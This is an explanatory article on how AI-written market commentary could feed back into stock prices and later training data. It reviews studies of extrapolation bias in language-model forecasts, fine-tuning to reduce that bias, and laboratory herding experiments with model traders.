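# AI-Generated Market Commentary and Its Feedback into Prices and Training Data

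## How AI commentary could feed on itself

AI commentary is writing about financial markets produced wholly or mostly by a language model. It includes news summaries, assessments of investor sentiment, forecasts and opinions. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. Many investors now read AI commentary before they trade, and some of it appears on public web pages, where developers may later collect it to train new models. The commentary could push prices in the direction it describes, and those price moves could then shape the next round of commentary and the next generation of models.

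Suppose a maker of surgical instruments trades at $50 a share. On Tuesday it wins a hospital contract that adds about $2 a share to the company's value, and the stock closes at $54. That evening thousands of people ask an AI assistant why the stock jumped. The assistant searches the web, finds positive headlines and analyst notes from that day, and returns a positive summary. Some readers buy on Wednesday, and the price rises to $55.50, so that evening's summaries report an 11% two-day rally. A few financial sites also publish automatic recaps of both days. Crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) collect the recaps, and a year later a developer trains a new model on text that includes them.

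Any of these steps could have failed. The readers might have decided they had missed the move, or sold to take a profit, and the developer might have thrown the recaps away as junk.

The same stock is enough to fix some vocabulary. Its *fundamental value* is what the share is worth on the company's expected future income, whatever the current price: about $52 after the contract, if $50 was right to begin with. *Momentum* is the tendency of prices that have risen or fallen to keep doing so for a time, and it is a property of prices. *Extrapolation* is a property of forecasts: the forecaster expects the recent trend to continue and gives recent returns more weight than the data justify. (Since momentum sometimes exists, a bullish summary after a rise isn't automatically a biased one.)

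*Herding* means setting aside one's own information to follow what others are doing. *Correlated response* means many traders acting alike because they received the same signal or used the same model, without copying one another. A trader herds if she studies the contract, thinks $54 is too high, and buys anyway because everybody else is buying. If a thousand people each read much the same summary and take it at face value, their response is correlated, though they may have no idea what the others are doing. The two look the same on a price chart, but giving readers more varied summaries would reduce correlated response and do little about herding. Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) make the same distinction in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, and list herding separately from collusion, market concentration and the "monoculture" that results when everyone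 relies on similar models.

### Where a model's market news comes from

During training, software feeds the model passages from the *training corpus*, the text its developer has gathered. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the actual next word slightly more probable. After trillions of words, the weights reflect grammar, facts, and habits such as which verbs go with "shares" or how often an article about a rally ends on a cautious note. One article barely changes these probabilities, but thousands of similar articles can change them a good deal. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and ratings of its replies, which changes its tone and may override some of the habits.

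A language model's training data stops at a cutoff date, so its weights contain nothing about later events. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models that trade, describes tests in which models reproduced exact index levels and returns from before their cutoff but none from after it. The real cutoff can also be earlier than the advertised one. In one study the survey covers, the gap was three to six months for the 2026 models.

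An AI assistant that explains a price jump on the day it happens needs *retrieval*, in which software fetches current documents and adds them to the model's input with the user's question. This does not change the model's weights. The facts in the summary come from the retrieved documents, but how the model weighs and phrases them depends heavily on its training data.

Feedback has two routes. In the *price loop*, which runs through retrieval and takes minutes to weeks, a price move prompts commentary, the commentary prompts trades, and the trades move the price again. In the *training loop*, which runs through the corpus and takes months to years, sites publish commentary that enters training text and shapes later models. A price far above fundamental value gives other traders a reason to bet against it, which limits the price loop. Nobody earns a trading profit by correcting a stale recap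 on a website, so the closest thing to a check on the training loop is the developer's interest in clean data.

### The argument in seven claims

Spelled out, the worry is a chain:

1. Language models write or summarise a notable share of market commentary.
2. That commentary leans with the recent trend, bullish after rises and gloomy after falls.
3. Readers act on it, in the same direction.
4. Their trades move prices further than the information warrants.
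5. The price move becomes material for the next round of commentary.
6. Commentary enters the training corpora of later models.
7. Training on it makes those models more trend-following, or more alike.

The price loop depends on claims 1 to 5. The training loop depends only on claims 1, 6 and 7, and because it runs through text alone, it could in principle operate without anybody placing a trade. It also depends on claim 2 if it passes on trend-following and not just sameness, and it affects prices only if claims 3 and 4 hold for the readers of the later models. Researchers call text that a model has produced *synthetic text*. An extreme version of claim 7 is known as *model collapse*, in which models trained over successive generations on the output of earlier ones lose variety and accuracy.

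The loops could also reinforce each other. If bullish recaps helped push the instrument maker's shares to $55.50, the training corpus a year later would contain bullish recaps followed by a price rise. The recaps would then appear to have predicted a rise they had partly caused.

Claim 4 separates the worry from the ordinary working of markets. If the price had reached only $51 on Tuesday, and AI summaries had brought in buyers who took it to $52, the commentary would have made the market more accurate. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2024) offers some evidence of this benign effect. It examines US share prices just after the Federal Reserve releases the minutes of its rate-setting committee, a long and complicated document. After language models arrived, the price move in the first 45 seconds tended to be a better guide than before to where prices stood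 after fifteen minutes. This evidence is thin, because the comparison had fifteen releases on each side and the dividing line was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind today's models), five years before ChatGPT came out.

The strength of the price loop depends on its *loop gain*, which is how much further price movement each unit of movement causes through commentary in the next round. At a gain of 0.3, a $1 rise leads to another 30 cents in the next round. The gain is roughly how strongly commentary leans with a price move, times how much buying that lean produces, times how far the buying pushes the price. Halving any one of these halves the gain, so a safeguard can weaken the loop by acting on a single link. Claim 5 is slightly different, because without it commentary would still push the price once, but the process would then stop.

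A long chain should also temper the alarm. If the five claims of the price loop were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five held would be about a third. (The claims are really matters of degree, and they probably aren't independent, so the figure is only a reminder that a plausible story with many steps can be an improbable one.)

### Who raised the worry

Official bodies have approached this issue through trading rather than commentary. Market participants consulted for the IMF's 2024 report cited herding and market concentration as a key risk of wider AI adoption. They considered this especially relevant if trading strategies came largely from open-source models trained on similar data from the same few vendors.

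A month later the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The FSB said firms might end up with the same models and data if they imitate one another's choices, if few models are good enough to use, or if vendors don't disclose their training data and users share sources without knowing it. A shock could then hit a whole segment of the industry as if it were one institution. The report also contains an early official mention of the training loop, a single sentence saying that correlations could grow if AI output on the internet "is recycled into future training".

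The FSB also expected language models to have minimal effect on market correlations if financial firms use them mainly to draft documents and look things up, and it said that properly customised AI advice could make investors more diverse. Hansen and Lee frame the disagreement as two hypotheses. Either AI agents trade more rationally than people and steady the market, or they inherit human biases from their training data and unsettle it. The results of their experiment were closer to the first hypothesis.

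The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that advanced AI trading could leave firms with correlated positions, which would amplify a shock. In 2026, after a committee of MPs accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach, the Bank replied that it was already simulating AI "herding" in sell-offs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In June, its deputy governor Breeden (2026) raised the subject with an international audience of central bankers in *Agents of change*, a speech given in Portugal. The Next Web (2026) summarized the danger she described as AI agents acting identically on the same signal, even if none of them is irrational. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what happens if many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial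 AI* (2026).

Much of what officials call herding is correlated response in the sense used here. They worry mostly about institutions and autonomous agents, and less about a person reading a summary on a phone. Two economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, discussed a case closer to that person's in a July 2025 blog post covered by Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine. They described "vibe trading", in which retail investors ask an AI for a strategy and carry it out without much scrutiny. This is claim 3, with correlated response as the expected result.

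### How many investors use AI

Survey estimates from 2026 of the share of investors who use AI range from 14% to about 80%, partly because different organizations asked different questions. The polling company YouGov produced the lowest figure. Several of the higher ones come from businesses that serve retail investors and benefit from the impression that AI use is widespread. SoFi, a US firm that sells investing services, ran the survey in WFTV's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026). The markets website Investing.com ran the one in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Nearly Two-Thirds Of Retail Investors Now Use AI To Inform Investment Decisions* (2026), and an investor-information company surveyed investors worldwide for Finimize's *40% of retail investors use AI for research weekly* (2026).

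The fund industry also has a stake. Fidelity International, an asset manager, supplied the numbers in IFA Magazine's *One in four UK retail investors now use AI*, and the Investment Association, the trade body of UK fund managers, partnered with Opinium on *AI and Investing*. The UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has no products to sell, but its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* covers only people aged 18 to 40.

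| Source | Survey run by | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | YouGov | 854 US investors without a current adviser | Uses AI to learn about investment products or strategies | 14% |
| IFA Magazine | Fidelity International | 1,000 UK retail investors | Uses generative AI to help inform investment decisions | 23% |
| Finimize | Finimize | 2,808 retail investors worldwide | Uses AI for research weekly | 40% |
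| Opinium | Opinium, with the Investment Association | 836 UK retail investors | Has used AI for information related to investing | 54% |
| Hedge Fund Alpha | Investing.com | 938 US investors | Has used AI to assist with investment decisions | 62% |
| WFTV | SoFi | The investors among 1,000 US adults | Turns to AI for investing questions | 75% |
| FCA | FCA | 666 UK adults aged 18–40 who invest or are considering it | Has used AI for help with investing | about 80% |

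Much of the difference between the surveys comes from their wording. Investing.com's 62% includes anyone who has ever tried AI, and Crowdfund Insider's *Survey Indicates Majority of Retail Investors Using AI to Guide Decisions* (2026) breaks that down into 24% who use it regularly, 27% occasionally and 11% who have used it once or twice. The share of regular users is therefore close to Fidelity's 23%. About a quarter of British and American retail investors seem to use AI regularly, and many more have tried it.

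The price loop depends more on how much money is involved than on how many investors use AI. YouGov found that 25% of Gen Z investors used AI in this way, compared with 4% of Baby Boomers. Older people generally have larger portfolios, so the share of retail money behind AI-informed decisions is probably smaller than the share of investors who use AI. Some of this use also isn't commentary. In Opinium's survey, only 11% had asked AI for investment ideas, fewer than had used it to explain financial terms.

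Claim 3 also requires readers to act, and surveys differ on how often they do. SoFi reports that 86% of investors who use AI have made a decision based on it. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, for which the research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults in April 2026, found less reliance on AI. About a third of those who had shopped for investments or pensions had used AI to help. But across six financial products, from current accounts to shares, only 14% to 25% of AI users followed its suggestion, while 62% to 80% compared it with other information. These comparisons are reassuring as long as the other information is independent. Checking an AI summary against a news page that another model wrote from the same headlines adds very little.

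Professional investors move far more money, and they seem to use AI more. Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions* cites a survey by the Center for Audit Quality, a US auditors' body, and KRC Research, which found that 68% of institutional investors made extensive or moderate use of AI in investment research and decisions. Some systems don't need a human reader. Ren and colleagues describe agents that take in market data, write an investment thesis and place the order themselves, in some cases with real money.

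## Whether models lean towards the recent trend

Claim 2 in the chain is that AI commentary leans with the recent trend. At least three different behaviours could produce that lean, and discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish them. If someone asks an AI assistant about the surgical instrument maker from the earlier example, whose shares rose 11% in two days, the assistant might write a positive summary simply because that day's articles are positive. This is repetition, and it can be accurate, since the company did win a contract. The assistant might also forecast that the shares will keep rising, which could be extrapolation. Or it might recommend buying the shares because they have gone up.

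These behaviours can easily occur separately. A glowing summary can end with a warning that the price already reflects the news, and a model can forecast a rise while advising a cautious reader to stay out. They also have different causes. If the lean comes from the articles, better forecasting won't remove it. Economists have mostly studied forecasts, because a forecast is a number they can compare with what happened.

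### Measuring extrapolation

The usual tool is a regression, a statistical procedure that finds the weights that best reproduce a set of answers. Economists collect many forecasts, together with the past returns that the forecaster saw, and estimate

forecast = *a* + *b*₁ × (latest return) + *b*₂ × (the return before that) + *b*₃ × (the one before that) + …

The *b*'s are the weights on each past return. As an invented example, suppose a model's weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the constant *a* is zero, and a stock returned +5% last week, +2% the week before and −1% the week before that. The forecast for next week is 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1), or +2.3%.

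Positive weights alone don't show a bias, because +2.3% would be the right forecast if returns really did carry over at those rates. To check, economists run the regression again with the stocks' actual next returns in place of the forecasts. Since about 1990 they have repeatedly found that individual stocks tend to give back a little of a gain over the following week or month. (Momentum, where it exists, tends to show up over longer periods.) If the second regression gave weights of −0.05, −0.03 and −0.02, again invented, the best forecast from the same three returns would be about −0.3%, and the model's forecast would be 2.6 percentage points too high. After a run of losses, the model's forecast would be too low.

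### Forecasts from bare numbers

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, ran this test on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. They compared it with people on Forcerank, a website where users competed to rank ten stocks by how well they would do over the next week. For each of 1,283 Forcerank contests from 2016 and 2017, they gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for the ten stocks and asked it to rank them. They left out names and dates, which might have let the model recall what had happened.

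GPT-4o's rankings mostly followed the latest week's returns. If one stock had beaten another by five percentage points that week, GPT-4o ranked it almost two places higher out of ten. The same gap a week earlier moved it up by only about a seventh of a place. When the researchers replaced each stock's weekly returns with its rank in each week, the twelve past weekly rankings explained 84% of the variation in GPT-4o's rankings, and nearly all of that came from the latest week.

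Human contestants extrapolated too, though less sharply. A five-point lead in the latest week raised a stock about two-thirds of a place in their rankings, and they spread more weight over earlier weeks. Their rankings were modestly correlated with GPT-4o's, at 0.28. People had news and opinions to draw on while the model had only the grid, so the comparison shows the direction of the bias more reliably than its relative strength.

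The actual returns followed no such pattern. Chen and colleagues describe them as showing short-term reversal, which is a slight simplification. The latest week's return, to which GPT-4o gave most of its weight, had no detectable link with the next week's. Returns from the second to the fourth most recent weeks tended to reverse, and those from the sixth and seventh tended to continue. It is less clear whether following GPT-4o's rankings would have lost money. The part of the rankings that came from past returns predicted worse performance, but the link was weak and statistically significant only in some versions of the test.

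A natural suspicion is that the model had absorbed something about 2016 and 2017 in training. The researchers checked by building new contests from 2024, after GPT-4o's training cutoff, and found nearly the same weight on the latest week as in contests from 2023. Several other changes made little difference:

- Adding company data, such as price-to-earnings ratios and profit margins, left the weight on the latest week almost unchanged.
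- Relabelling the same numbers as changes in cash flow had no real effect either.
- Price charts instead of numbers produced weaker extrapolation, but it still favoured recent weeks.

The largest part of the evidence on different models concerns the whole market. Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o twelve months of returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and asked whether the next six months would be bullish, neutral or bearish. They repeated this for 438 months from 1987 to 2024. When the latest month's return was five percentage points higher, GPT-4o's answer rose by nearly half a point on a scale from −1 (bearish) to 1 (bullish). None of the twelve monthly returns had a detectable link with the market's return over the following six months. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro weighted the past months similarly, and their answers correlated with GPT-4o's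 at 0.74 and 0.67. So the lean towards the recent trend isn't limited to one company's model, and the similarity between models also matters for correlated response.

The researchers generated artificial return series that ranged from strongly persistent, where a good month usually led to another, to strongly reversing, where a good month almost always led to a bad one. A competent forecaster would treat these very differently, but GPT-4o extended the latest move more or less regardless of how the series behaved. Its weight on the latest month was 6.6 for the most persistent series, 6.4 for the purely random one and 5.9 for the most strongly reversing one.

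### What better prompts can fix

Claim 2 would be much less worrying if adding a sentence to the prompt could stop models from extrapolating, because every company that runs an assistant could add it. Chen and colleagues tried four additions to the S&P 500 question. With the original prompt, GPT-4o put a weight of 9.17 on the latest month. Asking it to think step by step barely changed the weight, to 9.06, and asking it to choose a suitable statistical model lowered it to 7.61. Telling it to consider human biases and avoid them raised the weight slightly, to 9.65.

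The best prompt included a summary of research on this mistake, which finds that investors expect trends to continue and are usually wrong. It cut the weight by about 30%, to 6.21. The reduction is useful, but a forecaster who took the research seriously would have ended up near zero. GPT-4o had the relevant knowledge. When asked, it listed extrapolation among the biases that affect people who predict returns from past returns, and it could also summarise the evidence on reversals.

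The researchers also asked GPT-4o to explain its market forecasts and then condense the explanations into a common theme, which was upward momentum after recent positive months. This is the closest the study gets to commentary, and it reads like an ordinary market column. An investor reading such an explanation would see a reason to buy, regardless of the weights behind it.

Optimism is easy to confuse with extrapolation, but an optimistic forecaster expects too much after good and bad months alike. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns on randomly chosen stocks and asked for next month's return. Across 485 usable answers, the forecasts averaged 2.0%, while the returns that followed averaged 1.12%. Single months are so noisy that this gap could be chance (p = 0.11). The forecasts also clearly exceeded the 1.38% average of the returns in the prompt, which is a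 firmer comparison.

GPT-4o's forecasts were above the historical average when it was given a bar chart of the last twelve months' returns, but below the average with a line chart of prices over the same period. The difference, 1.76 percentage points a month, was larger than the average monthly return. An assistant's tone might therefore depend partly on which kind of chart its software retrieves.

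### Whether larger models do better

The models in these tests are all older than the ones investors use at the end of 2026, so the exact effect sizes are a poor guide to current assistants. Better models may extrapolate less. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several models an experiment first run on people. The participant sees 40 values of a randomly generated series, forecasts the next ones, sees what happens and forecasts again. The researchers used the forecasts to infer how persistent each model took the series to be.

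GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the study classes as the smaller models of their generation, treated the series as more persistent than it was, as people do. The larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to its true persistence. The same pattern appeared in ten standard psychology questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two.

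This does not fit well with the S&P 500 test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later and more capable model, still showed the same pattern as GPT-4o. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Bini and colleagues told the models that the series came from a stable random process and showed them 40 values, while the S&P 500 prompt gave twelve and described them as stock returns. A large model may forecast well when a question is presented as statistics but fall back on market habits when it is presented as investing. If this guess is right, it is a problem for market commentary, which is always about investing.

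The researchers also tested investment choices separately from forecasts, by showing models a stock's price path and asking how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in it. The larger models behaved more like people than the smaller ones did, investing more or less depending on how visually striking the path was. So a model's forecasts can become more rational while its investment choices become less so, and a good forecasting score isn't enough to predict what the model will recommend.

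### Retraining the model

If prompts remove only part of the bias, the next step is to change the model's weights. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, did this with Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a small set of chosen examples. Their method freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, usually less than 1% of the total. The fine-tuning cost a few hundred dollars.

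Each training example paired twelve months of a stock's returns, without its name or any dates, with its return in the following month. The researchers trained on examples from 2001 to 2011, used 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested the trained model on about 52,000 forecasts for S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024. They also tried two prompts on the original model. One told it that it was a sophisticated rational investor, and the other defined extrapolation bias and instructed the model to avoid it.

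| Forecaster | Weight on latest month | Weight on the month before |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, plain prompt | 0.394 | 0.111 |
| Qwen3-32B, "rational investor" prompt | 0.430 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-32B, warning about extrapolation | 0.234 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-32B after fine-tuning | −0.120 | −0.062 |
| Actual next-month returns | −0.048 | −0.020 |

Other things equal, the original model added 3.9 points to its next-month forecast for a stock that rose 10% in the latest month, but such stocks actually did about half a point worse. The "rational investor" prompt made this error slightly larger, and the specific warning reduced the weight on the latest month's return by about 40%. Both results are similar to those for GPT-4o.

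Fine-tuning reversed the sign of the model's lean for only a few hundred dollars, but it went too far. The retrained model takes 1.2 points off its forecast for a stock that has risen 10%, while the market's own correction is about 0.5. A mildly contrarian error is probably safer for the price feedback loop than a trend-following one because it leans against the last move, but if many investors used the same retrained model, their trades would all lean the same way.

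Fine-tuning stopped the model from chasing winners but made it far too optimistic about stocks in general. Its average forecast rose from 1.1% a month, which matched the average actual return, to 2.9% a month, which compounds to around 41% a year. This matters little to a fund that only wants to rank stocks, but an assistant that passed the forecasts on to readers would be giving very bad advice.

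Fine-tuning also didn't turn the model into a good forecaster. Before fine-tuning, the stocks with higher forecasts did slightly worse than the others, and afterwards they did slightly better. Both times, the forecasts explained about 0.1% of the variation in returns. Monthly stock returns are mostly unpredictable, so it would be unreasonable to expect much more, but a reader who sees a precise percentage from an AI model could easily overestimate its accuracy.

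Gao and colleagues suggest that models learn extrapolation from financial journalism, analyst reports and investment forums during training, and that human raters who believe in trends may then reinforce it. This is plausible and would support claim 7, the last link in the training loop, but their experiments don't isolate that cause. Qwen3-32B also overreacted to computer-generated series that had nothing to do with finance. When a new value led it to raise its forecast by 10 points, the outcome was on average between 2.6 and 4.6 points below the new forecast, depending on the series. Some of the bias may therefore be a general tendency with sequences of numbers, which cleaner market commentary wouldn't correct.

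### Choosing between a trend and a reversal

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent pairs of short arguments about 427 large US companies, one following momentum and the other contrarian, meaning that it bet on a reversal. In a pair about Apple, the momentum argument for selling was that the shares had fallen below their 50-day average price, so trend-following funds would push them down further. The contrarian argument for buying was that the sell-off had gone too far and a rebound was due. Every argument included a predicted move of exactly 5%, and each style had as many arguments for buying as for selling. Six other models then had to choose between buying and selling, with no option to hold.

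All six models chose the contrarian argument more often. The difference was statistically significant for four: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost evenly split. A gap of 31 percentage points for the sixth model, Mistral's, wasn't significant, while one of 25 points for DeepSeek-V3 was, so the win rates for some models presumably rest on few decisions. The preferences were also hard to change. Even when the argument against a model's favoured style promised a 15% move and the argument for it only 5%, most models switched less than 60% of the time.

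Both findings can hold because the tasks are different. Chen and colleagues gave a model numbers and asked what came next, and the model extended the trend. Lee and colleagues gave models two written arguments and asked which was better. The contrarian argument sounds like the advice in investment textbooks, while "it has been falling, so it will keep falling" sounds naive. GPT-4o could describe the evidence on reversals when asked, but did not use it when forecasting. A model like that could easily pick the contrarian argument once someone had written it out. If so, it would forecast further gains for the instrument maker at $55.50 when given the list of recent returns, but advise selling if the prompt included a well-written case that the rally had gone too far.

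The two results are also hard to compare directly for other reasons. No model took both tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both studies, but it made forecasts in one and only wrote the arguments in the other. A forced choice based on invented evidence also differs from what an investor would ask. Lee and colleagues point out that their design suits reasoning models poorly, because such a model can compare the numbers in the arguments and pick the larger.

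The study also reports that most models prefer large companies, which would matter here because many of those companies became large through years of rising prices. The researchers gave each model equal numbers of buy and sell arguments about a company ten times and scored how lopsided its ten decisions were, so ten decisions to sell would earn the same top score as ten to buy. The scores therefore show that models are more consistent about large companies, but not that they would recommend buying them. The consistency could just reflect how much has been written about these companies.

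When every argument in the prompt went against a model's earlier preference, all the models dropped the preference nearly every time. A single supporting argument made them much more likely to keep it. The researchers treat this result as a check, but it may be the most relevant one for commentary. An assistant explaining a price jump will often have similarly one-sided sources, since that day's articles are mostly about why the stock went up. If the assistant has a contrarian preference, it will probably need some supporting argument in the retrieved text to keep it.

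### A trend that comes in through the news

The clearest evidence of repetition comes from an early study with a much weaker model. In *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, Bybee (2023) randomly sampled 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles a month from 1984 to 2021. He gave the headlines to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 one at a time and asked whether each piece of news would raise or lower the S&P 500. The model answered "uncertain" 58% of the time, "decrease" 27% and "increase" 15%, so it was not especially optimistic. Bybee then calculated an index for each period by subtracting the share of decreases from the share of increases, leaving out the uncertain answers.

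The index behaved like a survey of investors. Its average correlation with two surveys, one of individual investors and one of chief financial officers, was 0.47. It was higher after the market had risen over the previous twelve months, with a correlation of 0.32 in the monthly data, and high values tended to precede low returns. In a shorter quarterly sample that began in 2000, the correlation with past returns was only 0.12 and not statistically significant.

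GPT-3.5 was given each headline separately and no price series, so it couldn't have extended a trend in either. The index's link with past returns must therefore come from what newspapers choose to report after a rise and how they word it, or from how the model interprets such stories. Bybee leaves open how much each contributes. To check whether the model was repeating what it had learned about the period, he also tested it on 79 weeks that came after its training data ended. The index still had a correlation of 0.46 with the survey of individual investors, but this check didn't cover its link with past returns.

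Bybee later extended the method to 120 years of news. *Foundation Priors* (2025) reports that, in that work, industries with unusually positive readings from the model were more likely to crash and had lower returns afterwards, seemingly in part because of extrapolation from past returns. It also objects that the method ignores how much the answers depend on the wording of the prompt.

A random sample of a month's news is also much more balanced than the text an AI assistant works from. When someone asks why the instrument maker's shares jumped, the assistant searches for articles about the jump, so the text it finds is already selected for the trend before the model makes any forecast.

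## Copying the crowd and giving the same answer

Claim 3, that readers act on AI commentary in the same direction, is easy to believe because the articles an assistant finds after a price jump mostly point one way. Traders can end up on the same side through herding or through correlated response, and researchers have looked for both in language models. So far, the models seem bad at copying a crowd of traders but very likely to give the same answer as one another, though the evidence for both has large gaps.

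### What counts as herding

In economics, a trader herds only if she follows the majority of earlier trades and would have made the same trade whatever her own information was. She is a contrarian if she would trade against the majority whatever her information was.

Testing for herding requires knowing what a trader would have done with the opposite information. Exchange records contain only the trades people made, so researchers can't use them to distinguish herding from what Bikhchandani and Sharma called "spurious herding" in 2001, when many people's private information happens to agree. In a laboratory, a researcher can ask participants what they would do with either kind of information.

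Herding also differs from chasing a trend, since someone who buys only because a price is rising has no information of her own to ignore.

### Information cascades

Two 1992 papers, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that herding can be sensible for each person and still lead the group to the wrong choice. In both models, people choose one after another, seeing what earlier people did but not what those people knew.

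Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing, with equal chances. Each trader receives a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time. Assume for now that the price stays at $50 whatever people do.

The first traders follow their signals, so each purchase reveals a good signal and each sale a bad one. A good signal multiplies the odds that the share is worth $100 by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Once purchases outnumber sales by two, the odds are (7/3)² = 49/9, a probability of 49/58, or 0.845.

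The next trader gets a bad signal. It cancels one of the two extra purchases, which leaves odds of 7 to 3, or a probability of 0.70. To her the share is worth $70 and it costs $50, so she buys despite her bad signal. With a good signal she would also have bought. Her purchase therefore reveals nothing about her signal, and the trader after her faces exactly the same choice. Everyone buys from then on, which is an information cascade. (After a single extra purchase, a bad signal would have left her exactly undecided at $50. The example assumes that she would then have followed her signal.)

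A thousand people may eventually buy, but their purchases contain no more information than the first two extra ones. There is a 15.5% chance that those two were misleading and the share is worthless.

A fixed price might be a reasonable assumption for a restaurant or a fashion, but share prices move when people buy. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) adds a market maker, a dealer who quotes the price and changes it after each trade. If the market maker understands the situation as well as the traders do, two extra purchases take the price to $84.50. The trader with the bad signal still thinks the share is worth $70, so she now sells.

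| Signal, after two extra purchases | Value to the trader | If the price is stuck at $50 | If the price has moved to $84.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $92.70 | Buys | Buys |
| Bad | $70.00 | Buys | Sells |

The same thing happens with other numbers because the price already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed. Only a trader's own signal can make her valuation differ from the price, so she follows it, her trade reveals it, and the cascade never starts.

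Cascades become possible again if the price moves too slowly. Avery and Zemsky considered a market maker who doesn't know whether there has been any news and suspects that many trades are noise. Hansen and Lee use a version in which the market maker puts the chance of news at 15%, while the informed traders know that there has been some. With their formulas, two extra purchases move the price only to about $58, while a trader with a bad signal values the share at about $69. She therefore buys despite her signal, and herding remains profitable until the price catches up.

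Copying the crowd makes the most sense when the crowd knows something that the price doesn't yet reflect. The hospital contract is a poor example of this, because the news was public and the stock had already risen past its fundamental value by Tuesday's close. Anyone who bought on Wednesday just because others were buying was making a mistake. Investors do make this mistake, and Hansen and Lee give the example of GameStop, the video game retailer whose shares small investors bid up in 2021.

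### Language models in a trading experiment

Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had published in 2009, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded in groups of eight. They replaced the people with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, all well behind the best models at the end of 2026. One model played all eight traders in a group, in four groups, and then the next model did the same. A session worked like this:

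1. A computer secretly set the asset's value at 0 or 100 units of a play currency. The price started at 50.
2. Each agent received the current price, the trades so far, and its own past choices and reasons. It had to state whether it would buy, sell or do nothing with a good signal, and what it would do with a bad one.
3. The computer picked one agent, drew its signal, which was right 70% of the time, and carried out the choice that the agent had stated for it.
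4. The other agents saw the trade but not the signal, and the market maker adjusted the price.
5. This continued for eight rounds, until every agent had traded once.

Each agent answered for both a good and a bad signal, which made herding easy to spot. Hansen and Lee ran the experiment with a market maker who knew that there was news, which made herding unprofitable, and with one who was unsure, which made it profitable in some cases. They call it "rational" to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one, although this isn't always the most profitable choice. The table describes it as following the signal.

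| Share of decisions | People, market maker knows | Models, market maker knows | People, market maker unsure | Models, market maker unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Followed one signal, did nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Herded | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Traded against the majority on either signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
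| Did nothing on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Other, including errors | 8.6% | 0% | 3.9% | 0% |

On average, the models followed their signals more often than the professionals did, and no model herded. People didn't herd very much either, though the human herding figures are estimates because Hansen and Lee had to simulate how the original sessions probably went. The models also differed widely from one another. When the market maker knew there was news, Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 only 37%.

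The models avoided herding mostly because they ignored earlier trades. In one session with an unsure market maker, the price was 61.77 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, as if nobody had traded. The correct values were 96 and 83, both above the price, so it should have bought in either case. In this version, herding was the better choice in 37% of the models' decisions, but they did not herd in any of them.

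The same blind spot explains why some agents traded against the majority. In one session, the price had dropped to 15.52 after four sales in a row, and an agent said it would buy even with a bad signal because 30 is more than 15.52, treating the other traders' pessimism as a chance to buy at a lower price.

This seems to contradict the finding that GPT-4o extends recent returns, but the tasks are very different. Hansen and Lee's models received a signal with a stated accuracy and could calculate an answer from it. Someone who asks an assistant about a stock doesn't give it such a well-defined problem.

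#### Getting models to herd

Hansen and Lee could make the models herd through what they describe as guiding them towards profit-maximising decisions. Whenever herding was the best choice, they explicitly told the models in the prompt that it was optimal to follow the herd and buy (or sell) regardless of the signal. With an unsure market maker, the models then herded in 47% of decisions. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 did so in 75%, while Nova Pro still never did. The average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units.

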